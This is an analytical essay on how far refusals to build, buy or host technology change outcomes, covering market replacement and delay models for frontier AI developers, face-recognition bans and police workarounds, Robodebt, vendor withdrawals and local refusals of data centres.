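# When One Refusal Changes the Outcome: Replaceability from Local AI Deployments to Frontier Models

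## Two kinds of refusal and how to measure what they change

Refusal, in the study of technology, is a deliberate decision not to design, build, sell, host, train or deploy a system that the actor could have provided or accepted. Examples include a welfare office that scraps its fraud-detection software, an engineer who declines to write it, a company that will not sell it, and a laboratory that stops training an AI model partway through. The effect of a refusal depends a good deal on what other people do. If one company refuses to sell the welfare office the software and another sells it the same software a month later, the first company has lost a customer and claimants face the same system. *Replaceability* is the degree to which others would do what the refuser declines to do. It varies widely. A town can keep a system out of its own offices more or less by voting, whereas a company that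 gives up work on advanced AI leaves competitors with similar staff, similar chips and the same customers.

### Refusal in critical computing

Critical computing is the strand of computer science that questions what systems are for as well as how well they run. An early argument for refusal in this field, Baumer and Silberman's 2011 paper *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, dealt with small things such as vegetable gardens. The paper argues that a study of how people use computers may properly conclude that nobody should build anything. It also proposes three questions to ask about any planned system.

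- Could a low-tech approach do as well? A conference panel had suggested temperature sensors to find the warm spots in a garden, where tomatoes do best. Gardeners have managed this for centuries, and a neighbour's advice leaves no toxic electronics to throw away.
- Might the system do more harm than the situation it addresses? Worshippers in one design study feared that a hand-held device for taking notes in church would disturb their inner stillness.
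- Does the system solve a version of the problem that suits a computer and leave the real one alone? A carbon calculator can rank a hybrid car above a petrol one. It cannot weigh battery disposal against exhaust fumes, and it does little to suggest a bicycle.

Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves and advised their colleagues to keep building but to think more carefully about where. Each of their questions compares what happens if the system is built with what happens if it isn't. In a garden or a church, the designer's decision determines which of the two happens, because hardly anyone else would install the sensors.

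By January 2020, campaigners wanted moratoria on face recognition, and technology workers were using the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt to protest against their employers' sales. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) convened a 90-minute plenary discussion, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, at a Barcelona conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The session's website (ACM FAT*, 2020) lists speakers from Facebook, Google's Jigsaw unit and OpenAI alongside academics and civil-society researchers. Barocas and colleagues wanted the discussion to cover the politics of refusal as well as its ethics. They noted that an engineer or student who flags a project as unacceptable typically has no say in whether it goes ahead, because someone higher up decides. They also asked what happens once a moratorium ends, and whether anyone can regulate a technology out of existence.

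Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, examine refusal by the people whose data companies and governments collect. They describe any refusal by four facets. Autonomy concerns whether the refusal serves individual or collective interests. Time concerns whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm. Power is the extent to which it makes change possible, and cost covers the penalties refusers bear and whether they can reduce or share them.

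The power of a refusal depends partly on whether the person refusing can be replaced. *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) considers people who ask a company to delete their photographs from the collections that train face-recognition software. The company keeps building the software and acquires photographs of other people, often people less able to object. Zong's examples are Google, which sought out homeless people for face data, and the American standards agency NIST, which used images of immigrants, children and the dead. Opting out may also backfire, since a system trained without a group's faces could become less accurate for that group. Zong contrasts this with the First Nations in Canada, whose Information Governance Centre set out principles of data ownership, control, access and possession in 1998 and used them to design a national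 health survey that First Nations govern. Researchers cannot learn about the health of a particular community by studying a different one, which gave the First Nations bargaining power that a single Flickr user lacks.

Zong counts effort, money, safety and friendships among the costs of refusal. In 2014, the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from companies. She paid cash for everything, built her own phone, and lost contact with some of her family. Other refusals get easier or safer as more people join. Tor, a volunteer network for anonymous internet use, hides each user better when it has more users. Refusing alone can therefore be much harder or riskier than refusing with others, which is the attraction of a *conditional commitment*, a promise to stop or slow down if named others do the same.

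Zong and Matias wrote for people with little institutional power, and they warn that research centred on designers and policymakers can push those people aside. A public agency or an AI company can refuse a whole system, while an individual can only withhold a photograph. Whether that gives the institution more power to change the outcome depends on how far its authority extends.

### Authority over a territory and authority over oneself

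A *binding refusal* is a refusal by someone with authority over the whole place or use concerned, so that no one else may lawfully supply the system there. For example, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, so a vendor turned away by one city department cannot lawfully supply another. The ban reaches as far as the harm its supporters feared most, which was that the city's police would misidentify its residents, because the city can tell its police what to buy. Zong rates such bans as high in power and high in cost, because they take activists and lawmakers years of work.

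An *abstention* binds only the refuser and leaves others free to supply the same thing. Acting alone, a *frontier developer* (a company or state able to train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) can offer only an abstention. It has authority over its own laboratories, but the harms it fears can come from anyone's. For example, a hospital that runs flawed software is exposed to any model able to find the flaw. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that one of the company's models had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. One developer's abstention protects the hospital only until another developer builds a model that can find the flaw.

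The same act can be either binding or an abstention, depending on the harm being considered. A national government that prohibits a certain kind of training binds every company in its territory, but it only abstains with respect to companies abroad. A country's ban on police use of a system may be binding in every way that matters to a resident worried about arrest, while a ban on building the system there may do little for a resident worried about attacks from overseas.

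An abstention can change several things besides who leads, though Anthropic argues that a lone pause would mainly change who the front-runner is.

### What a refusal can change

Most obviously, a refusal can change the quantity supplied. If a cloud company stops renting servers for a certain use, its rivals may not make up the whole amount, and some customers may go without. The *replaced share* is the fraction of the refused activity that others take up because of the refusal.

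A refusal can also postpone the system's arrival, even if it doesn't prevent it. The length of the postponement is the *delay*, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Six months are worth more if hospitals use them to repair their software than if nobody does anything.

The *substitute*, the system or supplier that takes the refuser's place, may be safer, worse or much the same. When a careful company turns down a contract, a careless one may take it. Anthropic raises this worry about slowdowns in general, which could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious actors use the time to catch up.

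A refusal may lead other people to change their plans. A competitor might also refuse, or it might hire the refuser's staff and move faster. A legislature might take the refusal as evidence that a law is needed, and make what had been voluntary legally binding.

Finally, a refusal affects what the refuser can do later. A company that leaves a market gives up revenue and perhaps its best researchers, and regulators may stop asking for its advice. It may also gain credibility it could not have had while selling the product. These effects are hard to measure, while quantity and delay are easier, at least in simplified cases.

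### The replaced share in a simple market

Suppose many suppliers sell a service at a common price and one small supplier withdraws. At the old price, buyers want more than the remaining suppliers offer, so the price rises. The higher price leads the other suppliers to produce more and deters some buyers. The price stops rising when the added output and the lost purchases together equal the amount withdrawn.

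Economists measure each response by its elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by one percent. Let *e* be the elasticity of the other suppliers' output and *d* the elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number. Let *Q* be the size of the market and *q* the amount that the refuser withdraws. If the price rises by a small fraction *x*, the other suppliers add about *e·x·Q* and buyers give up about *d·x·Q*. Together these must fill the gap:

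*q* = (*e* + *d*) · *x* · *Q*

The others' part is *e·x·Q*, and dividing it by *q* gives

replaced share = *e* / (*e* + *d*)

Take a market of 1,000 units with *e* = 3 and *d* = 1, and let the refuser withdraw 10 units. The price rises by a quarter of one percent. Other suppliers add 7.5 units and buyers do without 2.5. Others replace three quarters of what the refuser withheld, and one quarter disappears from the market. (The elasticities here are for illustration. They are not estimates for any AI market.)

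The formula assumes that the refuser supplies only a small share of the market. If it supplies half, the other suppliers have only half as much output to expand, and the share of each withdrawn unit that they replace falls from 75 to 60 percent, assuming the refuser leaves the rest of its output unchanged.

This reasoning comes from work on restricting the supply of fossil fuels, where the usual objection is that if one country leaves a barrel of oil in the ground, another will extract one instead. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derived the formula for crude oil and called the replaced share "market leakage". They averaged nine published estimates of the supply elasticity (0.42) and 21 of the demand elasticity (0.33), which gives a replaced share of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 percent. They then drew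 pairs of estimates at random ten thousand times and got a mean of about 57 percent, so the result does not depend on using simple averages.

Prest and colleagues argue against "perfect substitution", the claim that closing an oil well changes nothing because someone else pumps the same barrel. This would require buyers to ignore the price completely, or other producers to supply any amount at an unchanged price, and they find both implausible for oil. The second condition is more plausible for some software, since a firm with idle servers can take on a rival's customers at about the same price. But when every data centre is full, replacement has to wait for someone to build another. Similarly, Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities because producers and drivers have little time to adjust over a few months. An early measurement of how far others have replaced a refuser can therefore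 overstate or understate the eventual replacement.

Two of their other points also apply to AI. A refusal changes the outcome only if the activity would otherwise have gone ahead. Retiring an oil well that was about to close saves no emissions, just as renouncing a product that a company could never have finished changes nothing. Replacement is also hard to observe. Nobody can identify which barrel in one country replaced a barrel in another, so the replaced share has to be estimated from elasticities. A refused government contract is easier to trace because a named competitor often signs it. But a single contract is indivisible, so its replaced share is either zero or one, whereas the formula describes markets where many buyers and sellers make small adjustments that add up.

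Quantity alone leaves out the quality of the substitute, and Prest and colleagues have an equation for that as well. In terms of harm,

harm avoided per unit = refuser's harm − (replaced share × substitute's harm)

A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions over its life cycle, compared with a world average of 520. Not producing it saves about 350 kilograms if 57 percent of it is replaced by oil from an average mix of fields, and about 280 if the same share is replaced by oil from other oil sands.

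The equation also shows when a refusal makes matters worse. If others replace three quarters of what is refused, this happens when the substitute is more than a third more harmful than what it replaces. For oil, where others replace a little over half, the substitute would have to be about 1.75 times as dirty. The broad categories of oilfield that Prest and colleagues compare range only from 480 to 650 kilograms, which largely explains why nearly 99 percent of their simulations showed a net reduction. AI developers may differ much more than oilfields do, and there is no agreed unit for measuring their harms. The worry about careless competitors assumes that the substitute would be much more harmful than what was refused. The equation shows how much more harmful it would have to be, but not whether it is.

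If a city stops buying 10 units in the same market, the price falls slightly, other buyers take 2.5 units more, and suppliers produce 7.5 fewer. The market therefore offsets one quarter of a buyer's refusal, compared with three quarters of a seller's. Where the city's refusal is binding, no supplier can lawfully replace the vendor inside its boundaries at any price, so the elasticity of lawful supply and the replaced share are both zero there. What other cities buy with the vendor's spare capacity is a separate matter for their own residents to decide.

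### How much delay one refusal buys

If people care about when a capability first exists, the delay a refusal causes is a better measure of its effect than market shares. The first model able to break into a certain class of systems changes the situation of everyone who runs such a system much more than the fifth does. A simple probability model gives a first estimate of the delay.

Suppose five equal developers work independently towards the same capability. Each has an exponential waiting time with a mean of five years, so its chance of succeeding in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. The probability that a given developer has not succeeded after *t* years is exp(−*t*/5). The probability that none of the five has succeeded is the fifth power of that, exp(−*t*). The waiting time for the first success is therefore also exponential, with a mean of one year instead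 of five.

If one developer refuses, the probability that none of the remaining four has succeeded by time *t* is exp(−4*t*/5). The mean time to the first success is then 5/4, or 1.25 years, so the refusal delays it by three months.

That average combines two very different outcomes. In four cases out of five, another developer would have been first anyway, so the refusal delays nothing. In the fifth, the refuser would have been first, and its refusal delays the capability by 15 months on average, which works out to three months across all five cases. A developer deciding whether to refuse does not know which case it is in, unless it has already reached the capability and is withholding it.

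The delay from a single refusal depends heavily on the number of developers. With the same five-year mean, the delay is two and a half years if there are two developers instead of five, and about 20 days if there are ten.

Real developers are not equally likely to arrive first. Suppose the first arrival still takes one year on average, but one developer has a 60 percent chance of arriving first and four others have 10 percent each. If the strongest developer refuses, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of 18 months. If one of the other four refuses, the delay is about six weeks.

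The exponential assumption also overstates how long a leader's refusal delays a capability. It treats a rival that has worked for years as no closer to success than one that began yesterday, but rivals tend to follow similar routes a little way behind. In that case, a leader's refusal delays the capability by roughly its *lead*, the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of language models into a single index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay is about seven weeks. A developer's own newer model can end a stay, so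 the gap between one company and the next may be somewhat longer than that median.

The relevant gap depends on who refuses. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If every American developer stopped together, that average would be a rough first guess at how long China would need to catch up. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company that withholds a closed model might use that figure to guess when the public will have something comparable. All these figures depend on when companies chose to release their models, so they only loosely indicate when each laboratory first had the capability.

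They also describe a world in which the leaders kept going. Followers learn from published research, from the behaviour of released models, and from people who change jobs. The delay may be longer than the lead if a leader stops and keeps its methods to itself, because its rivals then have less to copy. It may be shorter if the leader published its main ideas before stopping, or if its researchers leave in protest and join a rival.

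Other people's reactions to a refusal can matter more than its direct effect. In the example of five equal developers, suppose the refuser's investors and staff move to the other four, so that each needs four years on average instead of five. The first arrival is then expected after one year, as it was before the refusal, and the three-month delay disappears. If two of the four instead follow the refuser's example, the remaining two produce a first arrival after two and a half years on average, and the delay grows from three months to 18. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If a developer's rivals have that policy, the delay it could gain by stopping first depends far more on whether they believe it has stopped than on the size of its lead.

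## Cancelled public systems and city bans on face recognition

When a welfare agency switches off its fraud-detection software, it has no competitor that would run the same software on the same claimants, so local refusals should be among the hardest to undo. Two studies of abandoned systems document fairly well who ends them and why, but provide much less evidence about what happens next. City bans on face recognition have a longer public record, which includes plenty of evidence of police officers getting around them.

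### Why governments and companies abandon systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab found 61 cases in which an automated decision system had been cancelled or paused in the public sector. These systems are software that helps an official decide something, or decides in the official's place. The researchers spent much of 2020 asking experts for examples and searching news reports and government documents. Thirty-three cases were in North America, 21 in Europe and seven in Australia and New Zealand. The team studied 12 of them closely, four each from child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

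Thirty-one of the 61 systems were already in use when they ended. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria that came before any known use, most of them on face recognition. Redden and colleagues suspect, however, that some of the police forces concerned had already tried it through outside suppliers.

Most cases had several causes. The most common was the government's doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 cases. Protest or criticism from civil society contributed to 26, critical journalism to 24, legal action to 19, and officials' worries about privacy, fairness or bias to 13. A company's decision to stop offering the product played a part in only three. Thirty-one systems were already in use when they were cancelled, and 18 of those ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

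Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked at companies as well as governments, and at projects that never reached the public. They first used academic papers, journalism and industry reports to identify six kinds of reason for abandoning a system, from ethical concerns to lack of money. They then searched a public repository of AI controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". The search returned 143 entries, 91 of which were about AI systems that had actually been abandoned. Of these, 77 had already been deployed. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system, criticism from the public or experts to about half, and legal concerns to about two fifths.

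Their second source was a survey of people who build or commission AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that respondents thought their employers should have abandoned but didn't. Ethical concerns contributed to three of these 17 cases, while technical difficulties, such as missing data or poor performance, contributed to 14.

The two samples differ so much largely because of how they were collected. A repository of controversies contains many ethical objections but misses projects that fail quietly for lack of data. Twelve abandoned projects from an open call are also far too few to estimate a rate for the industry. The survey still matters for replaceability, because a company that drops a project for lack of data or engineers gives its rivals no reason to drop it too. Three respondents said their organisation had found it cheaper or easier to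 get the work done outside. One of these organisations had been building its own language model to compete with the industry's, and its decision to stop probably did little to reduce the use of language models.

Both studies count cancellations, but neither count includes what replaced the cancelled systems. Chappidi and Singh excluded many systems from their 91 because those systems had come back or never fully stopped. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis and kept the rest. Many of the survey's respondents also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, given more time or staff. The 91 are the cancellations that had lasted until the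 researchers looked, so the share that lasted would be lower in a list of all suspensions.

### Robodebt and what followed it

Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts, known as Robodebt, is an example of a lasting cancellation. From 2016 the benefits agency compared the income claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight.

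Suppose a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights without work, but the software would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each and calculate an overpayment. The average could be further off for people with more uneven work, and they are the ones who go on and off benefits.

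Redden and colleagues explain that Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the state to claimants, who had to show that they didn't owe money. That could mean finding payslips several years old. The scheme ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, hostile press coverage and legal challenges.

Lawyers ended the scheme through test cases that Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought in the Federal Court on behalf of people with debts. In November 2019, shortly before the second case concluded, the government said it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It then conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission that reported in July 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". It had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued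 them for money.

The agency kept looking for overpayments, but its staff now needed evidence of what a person had earned in the fortnights concerned. From December 2020 claimants reported their pay when they received it, which was easier to check, and the agency later began filling in their reports from payroll data that employers send to the tax office. The new method did much the same job as averaging, without the false assumption. Only the government could have brought averaging back, because nobody else had the power to demand repayment from benefit claimants, and its defeat in court made doing so very hard to defend.

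The government did not make this refusal voluntarily, and it came years too late for most of the people with debts. It also depended on the method itself being legally flawed. In the Netherlands, a court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible welfare fraud, violated human rights, and the government gave it up. But in 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader law that allows public bodies and private companies to pool data to search for fraud and organised crime. Campaigners nicknamed it "Super SyRI". The new law covers different partnerships, so it only partly replaces SyRI, but it gives the state legal authority for something similar.

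### San Francisco's ban and the police next door

In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 to bar city departments from using face-recognition software or keeping information obtained from it. According to VentureBeat's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition software* (2019), Aaron Peskin, who wrote the ordinance, cited a test in which Amazon's Rekognition software misidentified 28 members of Congress as criminals. Departments would also have to get the supervisors' approval before acquiring other new surveillance technology and report each year on what they used.

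San Francisco's police had tried face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the supervisors voted to ban it, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The ban's effect therefore depends on what the police would have bought later. Police in many other places later bought face recognition, so it is reasonable to think the ban prevented some purchase, but nobody can say how many searches San Francisco's officers would have made.

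The ban also applied only to the city's own departments, including the police. Shops and householders could still use face recognition on their cameras. Fortune (2019) reported that about half of Americans were already in a face database that police somewhere could search. The ban had no legal effect on the FBI, whose system alone held some 411 million photographs.

By September 2020, 13 more cities in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government use of face recognition, and Portland, Oregon, had become the first to ban commercial use as well, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*. San Francisco gave them a model, but it was not the only influence. In June 2020, as protests over police violence spread, newspapers reported the first known false arrest linked to face recognition, that of a Black man in Detroit.

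San Francisco's police could ask other agencies to run face recognition searches instead of buying the software themselves. MacMillan (2024), who reviewed police documents for the Washington Post, found that the department had done so at least five times since the city's ban. Two officers sent photographs of robbery, assault and stabbing suspects to a regional intelligence centre in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the five searches returned a match. The department said that the requests broke the ordinance and that nobody had authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences on it.

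Austin's officers had more success, receiving the results of at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024 from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces built on billions of images taken from social media and other websites. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches, and they received the results of seven others without a clear request. Some of the searches appear to have produced hits, and prosecutors charged two of the men identified. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other.

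Thirteen searches in about 20 months is fewer than one a month, in a city of nearly a million people. These figures are minimums. MacMillan points out that investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports and that prosecutors in most places need not tell defendants about it. If the figures were complete, they would suggest that the ban had eliminated most of the searches a large police force with its own subscription might make. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches in San Francisco, most of them by two officers. The lawsuit, from the watchdog group Secure Justice, alleges many more. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) says the lawsuit relies on officers' emails.

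Police sometimes receive face recognition leads without requesting them. In 2020 it emerged that a face search at the regional intelligence centre had identified a suspect in an illegal-shooting case. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The centre's director told MacMillan that his analysts always send out a lead when they get a hit. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, claimed that officers circulated "be on the lookout" notices expecting other forces to run face searches. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

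Better drafting alone would not have closed this gap, because the San Francisco and Austin ordinances already covered information obtained from face recognition. Officers still used results from neighbouring police departments, and other police officers were best placed to notice. Supporters of such laws therefore value the right to sue. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that officials who are supposed to oversee other officials rarely have the resources to do it.

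Some councils deliberately let police keep using partners' face recognition software for certain cases. Madison, Wisconsin, passed its ban by 17 votes to two in 2020, with an exemption for finding missing children and victims of trafficking. According to *Madison City Council bans use of face surveillance technology*, a local news report, the police had no software of their own and credited their partners' systems with helping to remove 12 young people from trafficking that year. Five council members tried unsuccessfully to widen the exemption to cover serious felonies. The council meant to keep the benefit of these searches, so it would be odd to count them as a failure of the ban.

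Milwaukee police relied on other agencies for face recognition searches for years, although the city had no ban on the technology. The department revealed in April 2025 that it had been sending images to those agencies, and it was then considering a contract of its own. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that the department declared a moratorium on "any and all" use after a February 2026 hearing at which residents objected for more than three hours. The moratorium covers searches run by other agencies as well as purchased software. It is voluntary, so the department can lift it, although the city's police oversight commission had signalled that it might order a halt if the department didn't act.

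### Bans that loosened

A binding refusal lasts only while the people with authority want it to. California's partial three-year moratorium on police face recognition expired in January 2023. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* reported that year that a lawmaker who had co-sponsored the moratorium now proposed to permit the technology, and that legislators elsewhere had gutted bans soon after passing them. Anchorage, Alaska, adopted a new ban that year by 10 votes to one, but exempted investigations involving several agencies. That exemption may allow much the same kind of exchange Austin had tried to prohibit.

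New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post (2025) revealed that the city's police had secretly monitored a private non-profit's face-recognition cameras, which scanned passers-by continuously and sent officers alerts. This private network could do far more than borrowing from a neighbour, which required a photograph of a particular suspect. A rule about what the police may own or operate doesn't obviously stop them receiving alerts from such a network.

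San Francisco's ban on face recognition was still in force in October 2026, but the surveillance law around it had been weakened. According to American Community Media, legislation from early 2024 weakened the 2019 ordinance and let the police install 400 automated licence-plate readers. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (48 Hills, 2025) reports that Supervisor Dorsey moved to weaken the ordinance again in October 2025.

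In August 2026 the San Francisco police began a three-year, $198,000 contract for BriefCam, software that condenses hours of footage and can follow people and vehicles through it. Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reports that the city's version has no face recognition. Watchdog groups say it can still pick people out by characteristics such as height, gender and race, and they call the purchase a workaround. The department says it needs the software to investigate violent vehicle crime without watching every video by hand. Either way, BriefCam does part of what residents feared face recognition would do. A law against one method leaves the police free to buy another unless elected officials must approve each new technology. San Francisco's original ordinance included that requirement, but officials may still approve the replacement.

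### The vendors' withdrawal of June 2020

Three large companies stepped back from police face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face-recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, with exceptions for organisations that look for missing and trafficked children. Amazon said it hoped this would give Congress time to make rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that the company did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

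These were abstentions, and they withheld rather little. None of the three companies was a leading supplier of face searches to American police. Microsoft said it had no police customers. Amazon's police customers could turn to NEC of Japan, the French company Idemia or smaller firms, all of which stayed in the market. These rivals could probably take on more police departments at about the same price, which would put the replaced share near one.

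The withdrawals may have had more effect than the sales figures indicate. Amazon and Microsoft run much of the world's cloud computing, and either could have offered face recognition cheaply to thousands of police departments that already used its servers, so their absence may have slowed adoption by small forces. The companies' statements also showed legislators that even the sellers thought the technology needed rules. But Congress did not pass any during Amazon's one-year pause, so the delay achieved less than the company said it had hoped.

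Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021 with no end date. Its service terms have since defined the restriction fairly narrowly. Police departments may not use Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, but they may use it to look for missing people. Microsoft wrote its prohibition into the conditions for its face-recognition service, and in May 2024 it added a similar rule for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. Congress had still passed no national law on face recognition by then. IBM's promise was the most open to interpretation. In 2023 the company took a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometric platform for the British Home Office that included face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the platform was not a general-purpose product and was not for mass surveillance.

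Clearview was selling to police before the three companies withdrew, so its later sales cannot simply be attributed to their withdrawal. But if even a modest share of the work that Amazon refused went to Clearview, the substitute may have been worse for privacy than the original. Police face searches had mostly used mugshots and driving-licence photographs, while Clearview's database can include anyone whose picture has appeared on a public web page.

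Binding decisions have restricted Clearview more effectively than its competitors' example did. After Canada's privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation, the company told them in 2020 that it would stop offering face recognition in Canada, as Redden and colleagues record. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric-privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide, and not to supply Illinois police for five years. Clearview's own rules have been less effective. It forbids police customers to share access outside their agency, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of search results. The Leander officer still pasted results into messages to Austin after that, according to emails MacMillan obtained.

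The bans limited detectives' use of face recognition more than the companies' withdrawals did. When Amazon stopped supplying a police department, the department could sign a contract with another company and give every detective a login. After Austin's ban, a detective who wanted a search had to know someone in another town and email one photograph at a time, in breach of a council resolution. A few did so, but this was much less convenient, and convenience is much of what makes it practical to use surveillance on everyone.

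Recent decisions about licence-plate readers, cameras that record where each car has been, show the same difference on the buyer's side. In August 2026 the council in Asheville, North Carolina, voted to end its contract with Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, but kept the plate readers that another company, Axon, had installed in police cars. According to WFAE's *Asheville Council cancels Flock cameras, loosens zoning rules for smaller homes* (2026), one resident told the council that the result was the same "just with a different corporate logo". That remark overlooks the mayor's concern that Flock's customers could not control who received their data, a problem she did not know of with Axon. Still, the city refused a supplier without ending its use of plate readers. It had also operated only 11 of the 86 Flock cameras in the surrounding county, and other bodies operated the rest.

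Bloomington, Indiana, let its contract with Flock for 11 license plate readers lapse, and in October 2026 its city council voted unanimously to ban all such readers, along with surveillance cameras whose footage outsiders could receive. The ordinance still needed the mayor's signature when Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) reported the vote. If she signs it, no other vendor can lawfully replace Flock as a supplier to the city police. Drivers will still pass plate readers run by the Indiana University police and the state police, because the council has no authority over either force.

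## Towns that refuse data centres

Unlike police cameras and welfare software, which act on the people of the place that buys them, a data centre mostly serves people elsewhere. A town that refuses one spares its residents the noise, the water use and perhaps higher electricity bills. It also denies a site to the companies that train and run large AI models, and those companies need very large sites. Beale Infrastructure, a developer working in southern Arizona, expects each of two sites in the town of Marana to draw 550 to 750 megawatts when complete, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a gigawatt can power about a million American homes, so each site would use as much electricity as more than half a million homes.

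### How a town or a state refuses

Most local refusals work through zoning, the rules on what an owner may build on each piece of land. In December 2024, Marana's council passed an ordinance that requires the developer of any data centre to apply for rezoning. The developer must show that the electricity company has enough power for the site, and the town's water utility may not supply drinking water for cooling. A council can also withdraw an existing permission. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously in February 2026 to remove data centres from the permitted uses of one site, less than two weeks after a proposal for the site became public.

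A city that runs a water utility can refuse to serve a site even where another government controls the zoning. State regulators have some authority over energy. In New Mexico, they blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve a campus called Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself in case the project was delayed or cancelled, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

States have also begun to refuse data centres. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for any data centre drawing 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium. Maine had earlier come within one House vote of a statewide ban. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40. Several measures apply only above 25 megawatts, so they allow a modest server building but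 not a campus like Marana's. State law often protects projects already approved, so the new limits mostly bind later applicants.

A vote against a project does not always stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

### Project Blue went ahead without Tucson

Project Blue is Beale's 290-acre campus near the Pima County fairgrounds, outside Tucson's city limits. The county rezoned the land in 2025. The plan also called for Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water, but in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement.

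Beale kept the site but changed the design. In December 2025 it agreed with the county to cool the servers with air and a closed loop, in which the same water circulates for years. The land sale closed on Christmas Eve. A company called Bobcat Tucson Water then obtained state permits to pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year (about 31 million gallons) from two wells. Beale expects to use about a fifth of that, plus one to three million gallons to fill the loop, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. It compares the daily use to that of two or three restaurants.

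Tucson kept its own water out of the project, but its refusal led the developer to turn to groundwater instead of the treated wastewater that city officials said they would have supplied in the long term. ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward* notes that air cooling also often needs more electricity, which was the critics' other main complaint. The city, the state's attorney general and local organisers all asked for a rehearing of the project's energy agreement.

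The city went on obstructing construction. In spring 2026 it revoked a contractor's water meter after finding that the contractor had been trucking city water to the site to keep down dust. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, which the contractor blamed on the loss of the meter, and some work stopped while the contractor looked for another water source. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reported that a Tucson recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews in July after a public backlash. None of this seems to have delayed the project much. When land clearing began, Beale expected to open in 2028, according to KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*. In December it still said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center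 proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

Project Blue is under construction on its original land, so anything Beale builds in Marana, where it applied two months after Tucson's vote, would add capacity rather than replace the project. Marana also wrote its data-centre rules eight months before Tucson refused.

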